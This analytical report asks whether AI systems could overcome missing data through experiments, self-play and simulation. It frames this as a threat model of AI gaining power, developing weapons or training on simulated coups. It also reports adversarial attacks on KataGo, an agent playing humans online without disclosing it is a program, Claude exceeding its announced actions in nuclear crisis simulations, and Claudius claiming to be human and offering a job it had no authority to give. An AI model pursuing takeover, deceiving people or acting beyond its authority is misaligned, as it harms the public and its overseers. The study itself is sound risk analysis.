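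TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to choose one. Models seem weaker at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other people. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a model of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves just as quickly.

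AI research is also an easier setting for experiments than a laboratory. Scoring a result usually took under ten minutes and involved little noise, and the total computing budget for an attempt was about $100. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. A chemist also works without a known scoring method, and has to deal with impure materials, instruments that drift and reactions that take a week.

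### Hidden laws and real laboratories

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested whether models could discover scientific laws they had never read about. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules, which differed from Earth's. An AI system had up to 24 hours to propose explanations, choose experiments and run them with simulated instruments.

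GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the cause-and-effect world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in the cause-and-effect world but only two in chemistry. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because they use the best of three runs and don't penalise false rules. A scientist given three correct rules mixed with two false ones would still have to find out which were true. But GPT-5.5 belongs to the generation that learned nothing from practice at Epoch AI's board game in July, so newer models may do better. The results are good evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat laws they have read.

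In a second test, closer to engineering, the models had to combine 40 ingredients into the best possible material, using noisy measurements. Each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. GPT-5.4 needed only 22 or 23 when it could also keep general advice from earlier attempts. Which approach is better depends on how much each extra experiment reduces the score, and Rowstron and Chadha found that the models differed widely in how well they took this penalty into account.

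Real laboratories run by AI are at an early stage. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, describes a loop in which a general model plans the work, specialised programs design molecules, and an automated laboratory makes and measures them. The measurements then guide the next round of designs.

In a 2026 trial of this kind of design work, in which Adaptyv Bio took part, Claude designed small proteins meant to attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do, and succeeded with 14 of 15 targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Depending on the set-up, 22 to 35 per cent of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic considers typical. If designs succeed independently, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes 19 to 29 designs at the typical rates and 7 to 13 at Claude's. But a laboratory can test even 29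 designs in one batch, and the tests take weeks either way. Better designs therefore save time mainly by reducing the number of batches needed.

### Discoveries in old data

Some discoveries need no new experiments because other people have already made the measurements. Ruthenis gives the example of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. Biologists had failed to solve this problem for about fifty years, and AlphaFold largely solved it by extracting information that people had missed in data anyone could have used.

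By 2020, AlphaFold could learn from about 170,000 protein structures in a public archive. Laboratories had been working out protein structures since the 1950s, often spending months or years on each, and had deposited them in the archive since 1971. Ruthenis sees no strong reason to think that existing data couldn't also be enough to design nanotechnology, machines built at the scale of molecules. But AlphaFold's archive held correct answers to the problem it had to solve, for a huge number of similar cases, and no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built. The underlying physics may be known, but calculating how a large group of atoms will behave can be harder than building it and observing what it does.

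A more recent discovery also came from existing records. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes how Claude agents searched collections of DNA and found enzymes with features similar to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, the equivalent of more than two years of work for a single agent. Anthropic reported that its scientists gave only high-level direction.

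Credit for the discovery is disputed. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

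If people told the agents where to look, the find is weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising line of research. Either way, the pattern was already in the databases, and a large enough search could find it without a new experiment. Such a search doesn't show what the enzymes do, and their function was still unknown in early October. Similarly, researchers noticed CRISPR's strange repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.

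### Limits that apply to any mind

A better learner needs fewer experiments but can't always make each one faster. If a project needs 40 rounds of experiments, and each round takes two months in the laboratory and one month of thought, the project will take ten years. A system that thinks almost instantly and needs only ten rounds would finish in 20 months, and one that needs five would still take ten months. Extra laboratories would help only with tests that don't depend on earlier results.

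Researchers with poor sample efficiency run uninformative tests, mistake noise for discoveries and overlook patterns in old data. AI systems are improving in all three areas, so these failures offer little lasting protection. But slow or impossible measurements would hold back any mind. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to confirm that the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. Greater intelligence could not have made the eclipse happen sooner, and it can't replace data that nobody has collected, such as the positions of the dents in an unexamined pinball table.

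These limits are not completely fixed, because a clever experiment can measure something that was previously impossible to measure. Cavendish used a few metal balls to measure gravity, which people had previously studied through the movements of planets. The number of experiments that human engineers use today is therefore an unreliable guide to the smallest number needed.

The need for experiments is more likely to delay an AI system's development of new weapons and other dangerous technology than to prevent it. The delay may be short for a small change to a familiar design, but it could last years for a device that works on an untried principle, even if the system is far more intelligent than people. During that time the system would need equipment, materials and probably human helpers, who may also have hands-on skills that it lacks. Each of these gives other people a chance to notice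 the project.

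## Whether self-play can replace experience of conflict

Experimenters can usually repeat a failed test, but the loser of a war or a struggle for power rarely gets a second chance. An AI might instead get practice at conflict through self-play, in which it competes against copies of itself. Self-play needs no record of how people did the task before, and it has produced programs that play chess and Go far better than any human.

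### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example of self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, as a guess about what to play, and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are worthless at first. Training then repeats four steps.

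1. Play: the program plays a whole game, choosing the moves for both sides.
2. Search: before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly, but also tries some it has neglected. The share of attention each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's guess.
3. Score: when the game ends, the rules determine the result, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
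4. Update: training adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate closer to the result, and its move probabilities closer to those from the search.

For each position, the update reduces this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the probability the search gave to a move, and p is the probability the network gave to that move. A third term keeps the weights small. If the network estimated 0.2 for a side that went on to lose, the first part is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. After the update, the network can predict immediately what it previously needed a search to find, so the next search starts from better predictions. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games never become too easy or too hard to learn from.

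AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a later match of 100 games, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it had played about 20 million games after those four hours and about 44 million after nine. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so 44 million games is about 240 lifetimes of chess. Self-play can generate so many games so quickly that a system's sample efficiency hardly matters.

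Self-play works only if the program has the exact rules, the rules determine who has won, and a game takes almost no resources to play. The skill also doesn't transfer beyond the game. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

### What self-play guarantees

Self-play has a mathematical justification in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock, paper, scissors, a program that plays rock too often will meet a copy that has learned to play paper, and will have to change. Simple versions of self-play can cycle between strategies without settling, but better algorithms, for example those that average over their past strategies, end up playing each option a third of the time. Neither copy can then gain by changing its strategy, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

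An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in a balanced game. Suppose two strategies are in equilibrium and the first earns an average of v against the second. By definition, the opponent can't do better by switching strategies. Since the opponent gains only what the first player loses, no switch can push the first player's average earnings below v. The first strategy therefore earns at least v on average against every possible opponent, including those it has never played.

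If conflict were like this, the argument from missing data would be much weaker, because a system wouldn't need to know anything about its enemy's habits, training or culture. But the guarantee only rules out losing on average. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy breaks even, while a player who has studied that opponent wins every time.

The proof applies only to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the two share some interests, the opponent may switch to a strategy that hurts both. With more players, two may ally and ruin a third. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that once a game involves cooperation, self-play alone no longer guarantees good results with people, even with infinite computing power. Self-play can still work without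 the guarantee. For instance, it did very well at six-player poker, where players have little use for allies.

A small game shows what can go wrong with self-play. Two allied commanders must attack a town by the same road, north or south, without consulting each other. Each scores 1 if they choose the same road and 0 if they don't. Suppose copies of the system play both commanders, and each copy goes north with probability p. Going north scores p on average, and going south scores 1 − p. If p starts slightly above one half, going north scores higher, so training increases p, which raises the average score for going north further. Training ends with both copies always going north. If p had started slightly below one half, they would always go south. Both results are equilibria, and both give a perfect score when copies play each other.

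Now suppose that nine in ten human commanders go south, perhaps because their teachers did. A system that has settled on north through self-play will match a human ally 10 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it had chosen at random before training. More self-play won't help, because the system already coordinates perfectly with itself. Real cooperation relies on many conventions like this. Ten of them, each with two equally good options, allow 1,024 combinations, of which people use only one.

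### The experiment with Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a good test of this problem. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who holds 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order exactly matches that player's move, so allies have to anticipate each other. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

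For *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Meta trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without any human games. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the guarantee applies. DORA beat leading human players, with an average score of 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

With seven players, the results depended on the other players. The researchers had one agent play against six copies of another, so an agent that played as well as its opponents would score 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games.

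| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below par among human-style players, yet those players did far worse in a group of DORAs. The most revealing result is in the third row, where two copies of the same program, trained separately from different random starting points, were bad partners for each other, just as two runs of the road game can settle on different roads. DORA did better against some unfamiliar opponents, scoring 22.8 per cent against six copies of a weaker agent trained on human games. But the agent that began with human games and then improved through self-play did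 much better than DORA against SearchBot, so learning from human games works well in combination with self-play.

Starting from human play isn't always enough, because an agent can drift away from human conventions as self-play continues. In their 2022 work, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore built a penalty into the training. The agent maximises

expected score − λ × D

where D measures how far its choices stray from those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the road game, with λ = 1, self-play ends with the system going south about 96 per cent of the time, even if it started out always going north. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is too weak, and a system that starts on the north road stays there.

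Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions came first and third, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA came 32nd with 13 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people. DORA did better than its rank suggests, because 13 per cent is close to an equal share among seven players. It played well with copies of itself but was only a roughly average player among people, whose moves it had never seen in training.

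The full game adds private conversation. Self-play from scratch would fail at this, because nothing in the rules would lead two copies of a system to invent English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) describes Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system. Meta's researchers had records of 125,261 online games, including about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 of them. The language model learned to negotiate from the messages, and the planning system improved by self-play, with a penalty for straying from human behaviour. Cicero then played 40 games anonymously in an online league, where it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game.

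Cicero is evidence both for and against the argument from missing data. It outplayed most people at a game of alliances and betrayal, although only some of its skill came from human examples. But those examples were over a hundred thousand records of people playing the same game under the same rules. There is no comparable archive of people conspiring to overthrow a government. Today's language models would start with many human conventions learned from text, but probably not those of a particular country's officer corps.

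### Blind spots in superhuman players

Even with two players, the guarantee applies only to a true equilibrium, which real programs approximate. DORA was beating the best human players at two-player Diplomacy, but when the 2021 team trained a new agent solely to beat DORA, that agent won about 90 per cent of its games against it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives a more striking example. KataGo learned Go largely through self-play and is far better than any human professional. The researchers trained an attacking program through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though it lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the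 whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program, against which the attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of its games without further training. Apparently, the researcher had grasped an idea that worked on many opponents, while the attacking program had mostly learned how to beat KataGo.

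Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Training on examples of the trick stopped the original attacker completely. With further training, which took 8 per cent as much computing as the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games again.
- Nine rounds of alternately training the attacker and the defender produced a program that beat all but the latest attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games.
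- A different type of neural network had the same weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability. A program that only plays opponents that play as it does has little reason to explore strange positions, so both copies can keep making the same mistake indefinitely. The attacks became less successful when KataGo searched further ahead, but some still worked even when it examined a very large number of positions.

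These failures offer some hope of beating an AI strategist trained through self-play. But the attackers needed a huge number of games against an opponent that couldn't change, and they could look up how it would respond to any position. An AI system's developer has that kind of access and could search for weaknesses in advance, but a government that first meets the system in a crisis does not. The results also suggest that an AI system could do harm without being good at conflict in general. If it obtained a copy of the software that a bank or an army relies on, it could practise against that software until it found a flaw, just as a player worse than an amateur learned to beat the best Go program in the world.

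Self-play can also fail at mathematically simple games. In Nim, two players take turns removing as many counters as they like from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The perfect strategy, known since 1901, is to leave an even number of ones in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which is a losing position for the opponent.

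Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim (*Impartial Games*, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in March 2026). With five heaps, it correctly judged who was winning in about 90 per cent of positions; with six, in just over 60 per cent; and with seven, in close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hiding a single heap in Nim can make the rest worthless as evidence of who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chessboard usually gives some idea. The network's early guesses therefore give the search nothing to build on, and the cycle of improvement never starts.

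Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which can win from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which plays correctly in any position. Self-play rewards champions because it teaches a program to steer towards positions it knows. That may not be possible in a conflict where the other side has much of the control over which situations arise.

The Nim result is limited in scope. The network was small, and the search ran on eight ordinary processors, whereas 5,000 specialised chips generated AlphaZero's games. According to the web page *NIM*, a network that is also given the previous position can learn a simple rule for restoring the balance. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) says the findings don't diminish what self-play achieved in chess and Go. A language model might not need self-play to play Nim well, since it could apply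 the strategy from a textbook.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also adapted self-play to language models. In Absolute Zero, from 2025, a model invents programming problems and solves them, while a separate program runs the code to check the answers. In SPIRAL, from the same year, a model plays simple games against itself, such as noughts and crosses and a small version of poker, and its developers reported that the model also improved at mathematics. Such transfer could matter more than skill at any one game. But both methods depend on rules or a checker to determine the result, and skill at mathematics is only distantly related to winning over a wavering ally.

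Competitive Pokémon is an intermediate case. Two players battle with teams of creatures, and only one can win, but neither knows everything about the other's team. The system in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) first learned from more than a decade of recorded human battles, then refined its play using self-play data. The human records were useful even though self-play could in principle have worked without them.

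Another way to get human data is to play against people who don't know they are helping. Between July and September 2026, the system in *PokaiTrainer* (2026) played just under 2,000 games against anonymous opponents on a public website, without telling them it was a program. An AI system could similarly practise persuasion or bargaining wherever strangers already interact online and a failed attempt has no consequences. It would make far fewer attempts than AlphaZero played games, but a system that already has a good general understanding of people might not need many more.

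Some recent evidence is much closer to real conflict in its subject, though it still comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models had no special training for this, so the experiment tested what they had learned from text.

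The models brought considerable skill to the games. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. The models also described one another's habits fairly accurately. In the games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points, on a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

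Their judgement was much less reliable when circumstances changed. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, mostly by showing restraint, but won 75 per cent of those with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats. The exact figures mean little, because there were only 12 deadline games and they used different scenarios from the games without deadlines. But any player trained on an opponent's past behaviour could make Gemini's mistake.

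No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Training these models further by self-play in the same simulation could entrench this habit. A copy that never meets an opponent willing to concede cannot learn when an offer of compromise would work. It would become better at beating other AI models that behave the same way, which is a different skill from dealing with a frightened human government.

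### From closed games to real conflict

Payne's simulation also gave the models a list of 30 actions to choose from. Diplomacy offers more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a single turn, but the rules define them all. Real opponents can do things that aren't on any list. A losing government can cut off the electricity, arrest the messenger, invite in a neighbour's army or declare the contest void. Self-play prepares a system only for moves its copies can make. KataGo lost to a strange plan that was available to it in every training game, so a plan that its training had excluded would presumably be even harder to handle.

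A language model can partly avoid this limit by proposing moves in ordinary words, as people do in war games. Someone or something then has to decide the result of each move. A human umpire is too slow for millions of games, and if another model is the umpire, the system will learn that model's mistakes about people.

Conflict also has no rules that determine who won. AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games because the rules determined the result of each one. In a struggle for power, the same truce can be a victory for one minister and a defeat for another, so a developer who wants to train a system on simulated coups has to choose a definition of success. If the developer uses Powell and Thyne's test, which counts a coup as successful when the plotters hold power for at least seven days, the system may become excellent at holding power for a week but no better at governing afterwards.

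Some parts of a conflict resemble a board game. An attack on a copy of a computer network has two sides, software enforces the rules, and the attacker either gets in or doesn't. A duel between two drones is similar, if the simulator gets the physics right. Self-play could make a system very good at these tasks without any record of past battles, but they are mostly tasks for which data were already fairly plentiful. Self-play helps much less with the skills for which data are scarcest, such as judging whom to trust and which side a general will take, because those depend on what particular people will do.

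Human data can fill some of that gap, as Cicero showed, and self-play then lets a system learn more from the same data. No one knows how much human data a system would need for real politics. Cicero had the records of a whole online community, and its opponents had all agreed to play the same game. An AI system trying to take lasting control of a country would need cooperation from people who hadn't agreed to any shared rules. An attack meant only to cause damage may need no allies at all, so self-play could replace much more of the missing experience in that case.

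## Practising on simulated people and institutions

An AI system that trains by self-play learns how its own copies behave. It could learn how people behave, without dealing with any, by practising in a simulator. A program that imitated a ministry or an army's officers would let the system fail again and again without raising an alarm. If the skills carried over to real people, this practice could replace much of the missing data.

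### The gap between simulators and reality

Roboticists were the first to study how well such skills carry over to the real world. A robot arm may need millions of attempts to learn to pick up a cup, which would wear out a real arm, so engineers train the control program on a simulated one. The trained program often does well in the simulator and then fails on the real arm, because the real cup is more slippery, the camera sits at a slightly different angle or the motors respond late. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. Training can widen the gap, because a program rewarded for success in a simulator can also learn tricks that work only there.

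The standard remedy is to vary the simulator. Engineers change the cup's slipperiness, weight and colour in every practice run, so they don't have to work out exactly how slippery the real cup is. A skill that works across all these variations will probably work on the real cup too, since it is just one more variation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a program this way, using only crude simulated pictures with random textures, and it could locate real objects in camera images to within about 1.5 centimetres.

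The remedy works if the real world lies within the range of variations. Engineers know that friction, weight and delay matter, and can guess a sensible range for each, but nobody has a similar list of the factors that matter when simulating people.

### How errors add up

A simulator that is accurate enough for a short task may be useless for a long one. The basis for this is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

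Suppose a task has H steps, and each step earns between 0 and 1 point. In any situation, the simulator gets the chances of what happens next slightly wrong, by a share d of the total probability. For example, if a supplier really delivers on time in 90 per cent of cases and the simulator assumes 91 per cent, d is 1 per cent. If the simulator gets the points themselves right, a plan's average score in the simulator can differ from its real average by at most

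d × H(H − 1)/2

In a task of H steps, an error on the first step can spoil the remaining H − 1, an error on the second can spoil H − 2, and so on. These add up to H(H − 1)/2, so the largest possible error grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula is too pessimistic about long tasks, because it can count more than 100 per cent of the probability as wrong. Once the simulated events have parted from the real ones, they can't part again. The share of probability on which the two still agree after t steps is at least (1 − d)^t, which leads to a smaller limit:

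H − (1 − (1 − d)^H)/d

A simple case reaches this limit exactly. Imagine a simulated shop that earns one point every day. The real shop does too, but each day it has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that closes it for good, and the simulator leaves out this risk. Over 10 days, the simulator predicts 10 points and the real shop earns 9.6 on average. Over 300 days, the simulator predicts 300 points and the real shop averages 95. The table gives the largest errors for d = 1 per cent, as a share of the highest possible score.

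| Steps | Agreement left at the end | Largest error, original formula | Largest error, Lobel and Parr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 49.5% | 36.6% |
| 300 | 5% | 149.5% | 68.3% |

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that some researchers who let AI systems practise inside learned simulators keep each simulated run under about ten steps because of this problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds that better mathematics won't remove the effect of length, so any improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

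Longer tasks also take more data to simulate. In Kearns and Singh's proof, doubling the length of a task means estimating each probability four times as accurately, which takes sixteen times as many observations. The later formulas are less demanding, but doubling the length still means roughly halving the error per step, which takes about four times the data. Building a simulator takes data, so using one doesn't get rid of a data shortage.

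These are worst cases. Many errors are harmless, and some cancel out. An AI system can also check what has really happened every few steps and restart its simulation from there, so a 300-step campaign need not depend on a single 300-step forecast. Checking helps less if the early steps commit the system to a plan it can't abandon. The lemma also assumes that d stays small in every situation the plan could lead to. Nobody could check whether d was 1 per cent or 50 per cent for a simulated army in the middle of a coup.

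### Simulated individuals

Language models are an obvious choice for simulating people because they are trained on so much of what real people wrote. In an early success in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions from a long-running American survey in the role of each person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's relative accuracy as 85 per cent. Relative accuracy is the share of people's answers that the model matches, divided by the share that people themselves repeat when asked again. For example, if people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the model matches 68 per cent, its relative accuracy is 85 per cent.

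Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews aren't public, so nobody else can tell how far they had already covered the survey's questions. A second project, Twin-2K-500, used public data from about 2,000 people, who each answered more than 500 questions. It reached a relative accuracy of 88 per cent, but its simulated people, or digital twins, reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that the real people showed.

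Peng and colleagues then gave the twins a much harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as how willing a person was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. In all, 1,784 people took part. The researchers put the same new questions to each person's twin, which was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had been given the person's earlier answers.

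| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Only 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 1 would mean that every answer matched exactly. The twins scored 0.748, but random answers score 0.629, and a model with no information about the person scores almost as high as the twin. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that ranking two random people by their twins' answers gives the right order about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do clearly better, and the best set-up reached a correlation of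 only 0.23.

The twins' average answers were also wrong, differing from the human averages by about a third of the usual spread between people. Peng and colleagues estimate that interviewing roughly ten real people would give an equally good average (the exact figures suggest eight). Ten interviews are rarely hard to arrange, so the twins' averages are useful mainly when no one can be interviewed.

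Some of the errors had a clear direction. The twins' answers varied less than real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins knew more and reasoned better than the people they simulated. In a famous experiment on how people stick with a default option, the twins behaved as the published results say people do, but in a new experiment on the same tendency they didn't, apparently because the famous one was in the model's training data. This is a problem for anyone who wants to simulate something unprecedented, because the simulation is least reliable where no record exists. The twins were also less accurate for people with little education, low incomes or political views far from the centre, who would matter a good deal to someone simulating an uprising.

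### Simulated customers

Unlike answering a survey, persuading or deceiving somebody takes a conversation. The best evidence on conversations comes from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. A second language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's records. Two research groups replaced the simulated customers with real people.

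In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks an AI agent had never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed every time. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers. The agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time with American participants, close to its 50 per cent success rate with simulated customers, which the researchers had fixed by their choice of tasks. But the simulation was a poor guide to particular tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0 per cent on tasks it had completed 60 per cent of the time in simulation.

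Part of this pattern is probably chance. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still have a true success rate of 15 per cent on it, so some improvement on a second try would be normal even with the same simulated customers. The differences between groups of people are harder to explain by chance. The agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of the speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of the speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers were a worse guide to the second group. Changing only the model that played the customer also moved the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

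A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated customers were usually too easy. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators went through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, with a highest rate of 77.8 per cent. People often wrote very short messages and left out details, and they complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, and 1.0 per cent were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's.

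Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulators resembled people on a scale of 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. When the researchers described the differences to one simulator and told it to act more like a person, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, except among OpenAI's, so the gap may not close by itself as models improve.

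The robotics remedy of practising with many different simulated customers would help if some were too easy and others too hard, with real people in between. Four models specially trained to imitate people did produce lower success rates than human participants did, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following the instructions for their role. If nearly all the competent simulators are too cooperative, an AI system that practises with all of them will still learn to rely on too much cooperation. Even the success rates with human participants may be too high, since these people were paid to play customers and had no money of their own at stake.

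### A simulated shop and several real ones

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put AI in charge of both simulated and real businesses. In the current version of its simulation, Vending-Bench, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The model manages stock, orders, prices, daily fees and negotiations with suppliers, and its score is the average of five runs.

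The real counterpart was a small shop that opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than it had paid, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

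For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave them better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers' prices and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was one of the most useful changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London, although nobody had trained a model specially for shopkeeping.

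Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose discipline, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that Cash had the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. An AI system that checks its plans against a simulated rival built from its own model would face the same problem.

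Several failures in the second phase came from people who said something unexpected:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were keen until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
- When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.
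- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, employees convinced Claudius, without evidence, that one of them had won an election to run the business.

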